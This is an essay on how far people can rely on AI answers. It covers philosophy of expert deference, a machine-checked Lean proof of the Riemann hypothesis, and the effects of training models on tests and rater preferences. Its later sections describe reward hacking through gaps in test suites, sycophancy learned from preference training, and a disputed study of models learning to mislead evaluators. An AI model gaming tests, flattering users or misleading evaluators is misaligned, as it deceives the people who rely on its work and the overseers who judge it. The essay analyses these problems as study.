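# Epistemic dependence on AI: checkable tasks, contested questions and when deference is safe

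## Epistemic dependence, checkable questions and contested questions

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief, or acting on one, for reasons that another person or system has and you do not. A patient who takes a prescribed pill depends on the doctor in this way, and a programmer who ships AI-written code that nobody has read depends on the AI system. Philosophers have mostly studied laypeople's dependence on scientists, and much of their work carries over to AI. But the same chatbot will write a sorting program, explain a proof, interpret a crime figure and advise on leaving a spouse, all in the same assured tone. Anyone can run the program to check that it sorts a list correctly, but there is no comparable test for the advice about the spouse. Is relying on the chatbot for both one kind of dependence, or two?

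*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) opened the modern discussion with a list of things Hardwig believed without having the evidence: that smoking causes lung cancer, that the car kept stalling because of its carburettor, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. Hardwig argued that if person A has evidence for a claim, person B can rationally believe it without that evidence, provided B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are odd because they bear on whether A knows the subject and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. B can check on A by asking C, but this longer chain must still end with someone who has the evidence. Hardwig thought B's belief could be rational even when B lacks the training to do A's research, cannot judge its merits and perhaps cannot understand it.

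Nobody can avoid depending on experts, because there is too much to know and too little time. A talented person could train hard enough to stop depending on any one expert, but someone who tried to stop depending on all of them would end up with crude and untested beliefs, and so be less rational. Experts depend on other experts too. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it came about. The team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and roughly another 50 collecting data, then split into five groups, measured 300,000 promising events and isolated 47 of the kind they wanted.

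Hardwig therefore concluded that a rational layperson will usually defer to an expert, adopting the expert's answer because the expert gave it and not forming a separate view. A layperson may refuse if they suspect that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among peers, who can test the argument itself. Hardwig also limited the account to claims for which there is evidence, and had little to offer when experts disagree, beyond suspending belief or settling on one "on some admittedly nonrational basis". Both limits restrict how far the account applies to political and moral questions.

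### How a novice chooses between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no useful opinion of their own. Socrates raises a similar worry in Plato's *Charmides*, where he wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman thought Hardwig was too quick to call the novice's trust blind, and examined five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of bias, and past performance.

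Experts' arguments help a novice less than one would hope, because the novice usually cannot judge the premises or how well they support the conclusion. A novice can notice when one expert always has a rebuttal and the other never does, which is some evidence that the first expert knows more. Quick, smooth answers are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses also give them, and language models produce them on nearly any subject, whether the answers are right or wrong.

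Counting heads is trickier than it looks, and here Goldman gives a short derivation. Let *H* be the disputed claim. Write *X* for "the first expert believes *H*" and *Y* for "the second expert believes *H*". The weight that their agreement should carry is a ratio, which splits into two factors:

$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not-}H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)}$$

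The right-hand factor is what the second expert adds. Suppose the first expert believes *H* 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, for a ratio of 4. An equally good expert who works independently raises the ratio to 16. A disciple who repeats whatever the first expert believes will agree whether *H* is true or false, so the factor is 1 and the ratio stays at 4. Adding a hundred such disciples would not change it. The factor is also 1 if the second expert follows the first only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether *H* is true or false. Checking one chatbot's answer against another trained on much of the same text may therefore add less evidence than it seems to.

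Credentials have a similar problem, because they depend on the agreement of the people who award them. Bias is easier for an outsider to spot. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But knowing who paid gives an outsider a reason to discount one expert, which isn't by itself a reason to believe the other.

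The remaining evidence is a source's track record, meaning its past answers scored by a standard that does not depend on trusting the source. Goldman thought this might be the novice's best evidence. He explains that novices can do the scoring because a claim they cannot check at one time may be one they can check at another. Only someone with astronomical training can now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner could not have named the fix, but can feel whether the air is cold after the repair. Luck is a poor explanation when a doctor picks one effective drug out of tens of thousands. Once a novice has verified a few experts, it is reasonable to extend some trust to the people those experts train and vouch for.

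Goldman admits that such records are often unavailable. A juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up on the problem of how novices can judge experts, though it grants that novices who try to settle the disputed issue themselves are very unlikely to succeed.

### Domains with a test and domains without one

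The eclipse and the air conditioner each give a result that outsiders can check, which many subjects do not. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), the philosopher Nguyen sorted fields of knowledge by whether they produce such results.

Nguyen calls a field "obvious" when people without expertise in it can tell whether its experts succeed. If a car would not start this morning and the mechanic got it going, that is evidence of the mechanic's skill, and the owner needs no mechanical knowledge to see it. The same test can apply to a whole profession. Hardly any passengers can follow an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the discipline and therefore its licences and peer review. Obviousness comes in degrees, since checking up on an accountant may take some algebra, which many but not all adults know.

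Other fields are "subtle": it takes expertise to tell good results from bad. Nguyen's candidates include particle physics, abstract expressionist painting and number theory, where, to an untrained eye, a sound proof looks the same as mechanically generated garbage. (Software that checks proofs line by line has since changed this for part of mathematics.)

A subtle field may still have a link to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor runs or a bomb goes off. So an outsider can trust the engineers because their reactors work, and the physicists because the engineers rely on them successfully. Nguyen calls this indirect calibration, a term taken from the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher. It gives outsiders grounds for trusting a field they could never test, and therefore some reason to accept the field's own ranking of its members.

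Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" when it has neither a readable test nor a link to a field that has one. Morality and aesthetics are the most likely cases. A person of bad character will not recognise good moral advice, and no engineering project fails because its moral philosophy was wrong. Nguyen doesn't insist that any field is a perfect island, and allows for near-islands such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash, where tests existed but were so obscure that outsiders were fooled for years.

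Nguyen argues that advice can be useful on an island, where only expertise lets you identify an expert, because expertise comes in degrees and you can have enough to identify an adviser while still needing one. You have grounds to trust a friend who reaches in moments the moral conclusions that take you a month, or an academic adviser whose objections, once you have thought them over, keep turning out better than your own reasons. But you assess both advisers with your own moral judgment, so if your judgment is badly off, you will choose bad advisers and feel confirmed by them. Nguyen calls this trap a runaway echo chamber. For the same reason, there can be no credential that everyone accepts. Committed conservatives and committed liberals will not settle a moral dispute by consulting an expert, because they won't agree on which expert to consult.

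This is a problem for anyone who wants to grade AI systems on such questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) says there is no credible independent way to measure how well AI systems do where the stakes are highest and sound judgment matters most. It proposes turning experts' reasoning into written standards that automated AI judges can apply. In a first trial on AI news reporting, the judges matched the experts' consensus about neutrality and the quality of cited sources. This approach is useful where the experts agree. But where people disagree about who counts as an expert, a judge that faithfully reproduces one camp's standards will not persuade the other camp.

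### Contested questions are not always uncheckable

A question is checkable if some procedure would expose a wrong answer to someone who does not already trust the source. It is contested if informed people disagree about it along political or moral lines, and often about what counts as evidence too. Some contested questions are checkable, and some questions that can't be checked are not contested.

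Whether a program sorts a list of names correctly is checkable, and nobody's politics hangs on the answer.

Whether burglaries in a city rose last year is also checkable, although rival parties may argue about it for months. A sceptic can compare a chatbot's figure with police records and a survey of victims, and find out if the chatbot made it up. Police records leave out unreported crimes, so part of the dispute will shift to which count to use, but an invented figure is wrong by any of them. Nguyen makes a related point about partisan media, whose claims about climate change, economics and medicine can be tested to some extent by non-experts. If such claims survive, it can't be because there is no way to test them.

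Private decisions are the reverse case, because they are politically uncontested but can't be checked. Nguyen describes someone who felt hurt by a spouse's remark and phones a friend to ask whether it was malicious. If the friend misjudges the remark, no procedure would show the caller the mistake. Similarly, if someone leaves a secure job and has a miserable year, that doesn't show that staying would have been better, because they never see how staying would have turned out.

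The morality of abortion is contested and, as far as anyone has shown, uncheckable. People can check relevant facts about fetal development and the effects of different laws. But two people who agree on every such fact may still disagree about whether abortion is permissible, and neither has a test that the other must accept.

Merging the two distinctions leads to two different mistakes. Someone who treats every political question as a matter of opinion misses the checks that are available. Someone who assumes that an uncontested question is safe overlooks the risk in private decisions. That risk is arguably greater, because a biased answer about abortion has opponents eager to denounce it, while a bad answer about a marriage may have only one reader. Calling a question checkable also means only that somebody could check the answer. If nobody runs a program before it goes live, its users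 are no safer than if no test existed.

### What to measure

Dependence on a source has at least three parts, and researchers can measure each of them separately.

- How far does the answer move the user? An experimenter can ask for an opinion before the advice and again afterwards.
- Would anyone notice an error? An experimenter can plant wrong answers and count how many users catch them.
- Could the user do without the source? Here the experiment is to take it away and see how well the person manages alone or with whatever else is to hand.

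People depend more on a source the more readily they accept its answers, the less able they are to spot its mistakes, and the fewer other ways they have to find out. Dependence on a pocket calculator is high in the first respect and low in the other two. Shoppers accept its total without argument, but they would notice if three small items came to £900, and they could add up the prices by hand. Hardwig's physicists accept their colleagues' numbers just as readily, but they often could not spot a mistake in them and could not do the experiment alone. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a film is any good may hardly change their mind and could never prove the answer wrong, but they could read fifty reviews instead.

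Reliability is not on the list because it is a property of the source on a given kind of question, and a person can depend heavily on a reliable source. People usually worry about over-reliance, which means following a source more often than its reliability on that kind of question warrants. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) observes that AI systems increasingly outperform human experts, but warns that blind deference could lead to over-reliance if the systems have biases or hidden errors. To show that people over-rely, a researcher must score the source as well as the people. Without a way to check the source's answers, an experiment can measure how far an answer moved people but not whether it moved them too far.

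### One kind of trust or two

People can hold human experts responsible for their answers even when nobody checks those answers. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that this is not true of AI systems. She uses a common distinction between trusting a person, who can betray you, and relying on a thing, which can only disappoint you. Scientists who cannot check each other's work trust colleagues who can answer for it. Using ordinary instruments also involves trusting people, just as someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers. Koskinen says machine-learning systems are different because their computations are too fast and complex for anybody, including their developers, to follow in full, so nobody can take full, informed responsibility for their outputs.

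Koskinen gives the example of a small, round printed patch of jumbled colours that leads image classifiers to label almost any scene containing it as a toaster. Researchers designed the patch to do this, but it is still not entirely clear why it works. A company can answer for how it tested and sold a system, but it cannot vouch for a particular output as a surveyor vouches for a report.

*Investigating the Impacts of Generative AI on Information Seeking* (2026) doubts that generative AI systems count as experts, because it holds that expertise requires cultivated skill, moral judgment and negotiation with an audience, and that generative AI lacks all three. Goldman's definition is less demanding on this point. It requires a large stock of true beliefs and the ability to answer new questions correctly, and a system that kept giving true answers would come much closer to meeting it.

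Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies to Koskinen with the case of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Ortmann argues that scientists need compelling empirical evidence that the system is reliable for the purpose at hand, and trustworthy researchers who gathered that evidence properly, but do not need someone who understands everything the system has learned. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system may ask too much.

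Ortmann seems to have the stronger argument about protein structures, but the two positions are closer than they look. Koskinen accepts that opacity does no harm when an AI system only suggests a hypothesis and people then justify it without the system. Ortmann's defence depends on successful tests. Both accept a scientist's reliance on an opaque system because a check exists somewhere, and neither argument covers questions that have no such check.

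Some would say that all reliance on AI, even there, is the same kind of trust people have always placed in experts. Hardwig's layperson cannot check the cardiologist either. Any use of a track record extends it to cases outside the record, and scientists already rely on this. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold's predictions count as scientific knowledge although nobody tests them empirically and the system does not reveal the principles behind its success. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, models AI systems as testifiers, which makes choosing an AI system similar to choosing between experts. Good judgment may also be general. *The General Factor Of Correctness* (2015), a half-joking blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, suggests finding the economists who believed in early settlement of the Americas when that was unpopular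 and investing where they say, since people who judged one confusing body of evidence well might do the same with another.

The opposing answer is that reliance without a possible check differs in kind. A patient cannot test a cardiologist, but outsiders can count recoveries and deaths, and laboratories can measure the shape of a protein. Without any such check, the user has little to go on except whether the answer sounds right, which mostly means whether it agrees with what the user already thought. *The epistemic cost of opacity* (2025) questions whether doctors can gain knowledge even from a well-tested medical system if it is opaque. Success in one area can also bring undeserved trust in another. A chatbot that has repaired forty spreadsheets has a real track record, but only with spreadsheets. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have a history of taking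 markers of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they do not suit, and that AI tools for evaluating research are especially prone to this. Ordinary users may well do the same. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people's trust in machines depends more on their own experience than on technical documentation. Experience teaches most where mistakes are visible.

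Much of the disagreement is about whether success on checkable questions predicts success on questions that can't be checked. Between people, it sometimes does. One of Nguyen's characters defers to a friend about racial sensitivity, a known blind spot, because the friend has shown good sense on the moral matters that both can judge. This inference requires the two abilities to be correlated, as they plausibly are in one person's character. In an AI system, whether they are correlated depends partly on training. Developers can reward a model for writing programs that work when run, but they have no such test for moral advice, so they have to reward something else, such as the answer that raters prefer. A model trained in both ways could write excellent programs but give advice that is merely agreeable, and nobody could tell this from its record on programs.

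## A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Nguyen listed number theory among the fields where an outsider cannot tell a sound proof from garbage. In November 2026, a mathematician and an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture in number theory, in a form that even number theorists could not read. A day later, specialists said they had full confidence in the proof.

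Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers, which thin out irregularly as numbers get larger. Riemann connected them to the zeta function, which for some values of *s* is the sum

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. If so, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains, mathematicians have the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

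Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude, the company's AI system, and released it on 20 November with a four-page note and no paper. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis, which extends the same claim to a wider family of functions. In the note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas that worked in a simpler "toy setting" and steering towards the right analogue of it, after which "Claude began to leave me in awe".

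There was reason to be suspicious, since people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. Anthropic had also celebrated its stock-market flotation the day before, as a photograph in Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) shows, and Hardwig would let a layperson refuse to defer to an expert with a stake like that. But nobody had to take Alpöge's or Claude's word for the proof, because it was machine-checked.

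They did have to take Alpöge's word for other things. The note mentioned written versions of more than 250,000 pages, and Torres repeated the figure in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). Alpöge then admitted that the figure was a joke, according to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), an article that AI agents wrote and no person read before publication.

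### How a proof checker works

A formal proof, in the definition that Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives, is one that someone has checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does this, because there are too many steps to check by hand. Here is a complete one in Lean:

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := by
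  rfl
```

The first line names and states the theorem, and the second line is the proof. `rfl` is short for reflexivity, the rule that anything equals itself. Lean expands `rfl` into a full proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that accepts or rejects proofs.

The kernel checks that 2 + 2 = 4 using Lean's definition of addition. Adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and adding the next number up goes one step further. So 2 + 2 is one step past 2 + 1, which is one step past 2 + 0, which is 2. Two steps past 2 is 4, so both sides are the same number and the kernel accepts the proof. If you change the 4 to a 5, the kernel rejects it.

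Longer proofs have more steps and can cite theorems that Lean has already accepted. Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, holds nearly 300,000 of them, by Hales's count. But the kernel checks every step the same way, regardless of the author's identity, reputation or confidence. Suppose an AI system writes 99 nonsensical proofs and one good one. A reader who had to judge by its track record would be wise to ignore all 100, but the kernel will accept the good one and reject the rest. The author's reliability affects how long it takes to get a proof, but not whether an accepted proof is correct.

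Machine checking makes it easy to use proofs by authors whom nobody would otherwise trust. People needed about 20 work-years to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI took 11 days to produce 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

The fact that a proof compiles in Lean is not yet a reason to believe the theorem, because Lean lets users leave gaps. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) demonstrates the placeholder `sorry`, which stands in for a proof to be written later and closes any goal, true or false. A file that uses it can still compile, with warnings. In a 2025 discussion among Lean users in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone who had announced a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis conceded that it had been more like a sketch, and said that a rebuilt version removed all the added axioms and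 placeholders.

### What you still have to trust

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the one in ordinary mathematical language? Does the code compile? Is that statement what it actually proves? And is the proof sound, or does it rely on a bug in the checker? The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain and use the software, answered all four in the proof's favour in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

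The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about positive whole numbers: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is easy to miss but fairly harmless, because nobody will be able to prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone adds conditions that no number can satisfy, the theorem applies to no numbers, but the kernel will still accept a valid proof of it.

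Sometimes the code proves a true and interesting result that isn't the advertised one. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, some with Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though he notes that OpenAI never claimed it did. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

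Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom proved with AI, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it.

The Riemann hypothesis is a much easier case. Its statement was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before. As KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out, Alpöge therefore could not word it to suit the proof. In ordinary notation it amounts to this:

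$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0,\; s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \text{ and } s \neq 1, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A number theorist can compare the statement with a textbook in a minute, but must also check Mathlib's definition of ζ. The same 2025 project used its definitions to prove a classic theorem about primes, which would have been difficult if those definitions were badly wrong. The Lean community put the statement in a separate file that depended only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

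Every proof starts from assumptions, called axioms, and a careless or dishonest author could add the conclusion to them. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem uses, and its comparison tool lets a checker specify which ones to permit. The three standard axioms are that statements which imply each other are equal, related things become equal when you group them by that relation, and you can choose an element from any nonempty collection. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems use only these three. No computer can show that the axioms are true, but few assumptions are less controversial. Hales cites a 1997 result that a version of Lean's logic can be translated into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets.

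If Lean's kernel has a bug, it may accept a false proof, and this has happened. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it because of a fault in how it handled one kind of definition. Another user reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after that user's report, according to the official account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

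Their main defence is to use several kernels. Official slides from Lean (2026) list versions that different people wrote in C++, Rust and Lean itself. A disagreement between them can expose a bug that no single kernel would catch. The Lean Kernel Arena also tests these programs on invalid proofs to see which proofs they accept. Under Goldman's formula for agreeing experts, a second kernel adds evidence only to the extent that it would not make the same mistake as the first. Separately written programs are unlikely to share a coding error, but they could share a flaw in the logic that they all implement. The Lean community therefore also used two checkers that are mathematically guaranteed never to accept an invalid proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

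Anyone may run the checks, but few people have a computer powerful enough. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for anything until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people who believe that the Riemann hypothesis is true therefore rely on the people who ran the checks, as Hardwig's layperson relies on someone who has the evidence.

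They are still better off than usual. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, had a second kernel check all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the main theorems depend on, and it found no errors. Rubinstein ran this check with Claude Code, a programming tool built on the same family of models that had found the proof. That would be a real weakness if it were the only check, but the scripts are public, so others can repeat it without Claude, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT, among others, posted separate checks. People also had a strong incentive to look for errors, because finding a hole in this proof would have made them famous.

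Checking soon became much easier. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a longer edition for human readers. The next day Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted the short version in a five-hour run.

### What certification leaves out

None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. Torres quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who accepted the Lean check but wrote that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and expected it to take years to distil the ideas. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, Dehaye (2026), who used to work on the zeta function, found even the shorter proof inelegant. In the two days after it appeared, contributors merged more than 2,000 further changes, but these removed only 1.5% of the material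 the final theorem depends on.

Readers can ask an AI system to explain the proof, but the kernel doesn't check the explanation. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein says this plainly and calls the guide a work in progress. If the guide misdescribes the key idea, a mathematician has to find the error by comparing it with the code, which most readers will never do. Someone could therefore be right to be certain of the theorem but badly wrong about how the proof works, even though both beliefs came from the same AI system.

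An unformalised 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo, was posted on the day of Alpöge's release. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems within hours, and Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. Nobody can certify a draft like this by running a program, but a mathematician can read it, challenge its arguments, and perhaps learn something from it even if the proof fails.

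The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. It accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would accept one of the Riemann hypothesis. People know that the hypothesis matters more because mathematicians have spent over 160 years finding out what would follow from it. Judging what is worth proving matters now that proofs take little work to produce. One project aims to translate "all known math" into formal code, and Hales reports that its founder talks of the next trillion lines. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but worry about calls to do it as fast as possible, which they think would probably do lasting damage. Whether they are right is a question of mathematical taste and priorities, which a proof checker can't settle.

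The proof also doesn't make Claude reliable about other things, even in mathematics. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

### Proofs about software

The same kind of checking works on ordinary software. A general-purpose AI system translated zlib, a data compression library, from the programming language C into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI system then proved that compressing data and decompressing the result returns the original at every compression level.

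The theorem about zlib covers only data smaller than 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, or about a gigabyte, whereas the theorem about zeta covers every complex number. The zlib proof therefore leaves open what happens to a larger file, such as a long video. It is still far stronger than passing a test suite, which tries only the inputs that somebody thought of. The proof covers all 2⁵¹² possible inputs of just 64 bytes, more than any computer could ever try one by one.

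Choosing what to prove is also harder for software. Mathematicians agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis says long before anybody proved it, but most software has no agreed statement of what it should do, so someone has to write one. For the sorting program from the previous section, it isn't enough to prove that the output is always in alphabetical order, because a program that discards every name and returns an empty list also meets that requirement. The statement must also require that the output contain the same names as the input. Without that requirement, the kernel will certify a program that deletes the user's data.

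## Code written by models trained on test results

Hardly any software comes with a proof. Most has only tests, which compare the program's output with the right answer on a few inputs. Tests for the sorting program might include a short list of names, an empty list and a list with two people called Smith.

Since late 2024, AI developers have also relied heavily on tests to train the models that write the code. This makes tests less useful for checking that code, just as a test suite is a worse check on a programmer who has long practised against similar suites than on one who has never seen it.

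### Rewarding answers that pass a check

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a fixed check computes, such as a test suite or a comparison with a known answer. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of asking a model for a function that returns the *n*th Fibonacci number. Three tests check that it returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10. A program that passes all three earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0. Training then repeats a simple cycle:

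1. Sample several answers to each question.
2. Run the check and score each answer 1 or 0.
3. Adjust the model so that the better answers become more likely.
4. Return to the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times.

A common method compares each answer with the others in its group. Suppose the model writes eight programs for one task and five of them pass. The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625, and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. Each program's "advantage", which sets how hard training pushes towards it or away from it, is

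$$A = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A passing program therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29. If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

Training reinforces a success more strongly the rarer it is. If only one program in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. That is useful when the program really solves a hard problem. But a program that passes only because of a gap in the tests, while seven genuine attempts fail, also gets +2.65, because the formula uses only the scores. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checks in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that the method amplifies whatever the check accepts.

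### Rewarding answers that people prefer

No test suite can tell a model whether someone should leave their spouse. For questions like this, developers use a preference-based reward, a training signal that predicts which answer human or AI raters would prefer. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits their choices. The usual assumption is that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

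$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. You can also use the formula to calculate the gap from the percentage. If 60% of raters prefer the answer that matches their politics, the reward model fits their choices best with a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in that answer's favour, whether or not the answer is true.

This is one way that training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour what the user already believes or wants to hear. Without some clue to what a rater believes, the reward model can only learn which political views are more common among raters. But when people rate answers to their own questions, their wording often reveals their views, and the chatbot can then learn to agree with whoever is asking.

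A mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective, which adds up the rewards and subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for drifting from the original model. The optimal policy multiplies the original odds of the favoured answer by *e* to the power of (gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward between the two answers. If 60% of raters prefer the agreeable answer, the odds among raters are 1.5 to 1 and the gap is ln 1.5. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the model's odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the agreeable answer 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches that optimum, but it pushes in that direction.

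Preference training rewards flattery less when raters can see mistakes. If raters run two programs and 95% of the time prefer the one that works, working code has a log-odds advantage of 2.94, far more than a bonus of 0.41 for flattery. If they can barely tell which of two accounts of crime figures is accurate, and prefer the accurate one 55% of the time, accuracy has an advantage of only 0.20. Raters would then tend to prefer an inaccurate answer that agrees with them over an accurate one that doesn't, assuming the two effects simply add. So preference training is most likely to reward flattery on the questions where users are also least able to notice it.

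Most chatbots have been trained on both verifiable rewards and preferences. Lambert notes that reasoning models, which developers train heavily on verifiable rewards, still go through a lot of preference training.

### Does preference training teach models to mislead?

In 2025, researchers reported that ordinary preference training, done with no intention of producing deception, made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right. The models got no better at the tasks themselves, which were answering questions about long stories and writing programs. Other papers cited this result as a natural example of a model learning to deceive.

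Another group tried to build on the experiment and found serious problems in its code. The training software had cut the stories to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), so most no longer contained the answer. The reward model received none of the story. The trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time and then argued for it. When the group supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose along with the reward.

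The critics' rerun covered only one of the experiment's settings and did not repeat the tests on people. When they removed the information again and kept their other changes, accuracy dropped, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing information therefore can't be the whole explanation.

One of the original paper's authors replied that real raters don't have time to read long documents either. This is true of some raters, so the experiment may be a reasonable model of training in which raters can't check the answers, though it is a poor guide to training in which they can. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. The experiment doesn't establish how large the effect is in normal training.

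### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 800 of them correct. Every correct program passes its tests, and so do 10% of the wrong ones. Then 820 programs pass, of which 97.6% are correct. Now suppose further training raises the share of wrong programs that pass to half, without making the model better at programming.

| Wrong programs that pass | Correct programs passing | Wrong programs passing | Share of passing programs that are correct |
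|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 | 20 | 97.6% |
| 50% | 800 | 100 | 88.9% |

Five times as many faulty programs are now going out, but a manager who watches only the test results will see an improvement, because the pass rate has risen from 82% to 90%. In terms of Goldman's formula for agreeing experts, a correct program used to be ten times as likely to pass as a faulty one, and is now only twice as likely.

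These numbers are invented, but real tests also leave gaps. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding the tests for one standard set of programming problems 80-fold cut measured success by up to 28.9%. On a benchmark of software repairs, an automated attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The stricter tests are imperfect too. On a different set of problems, inspection showed that only about half the programs that passed the original tests and failed the extended ones were wrong.

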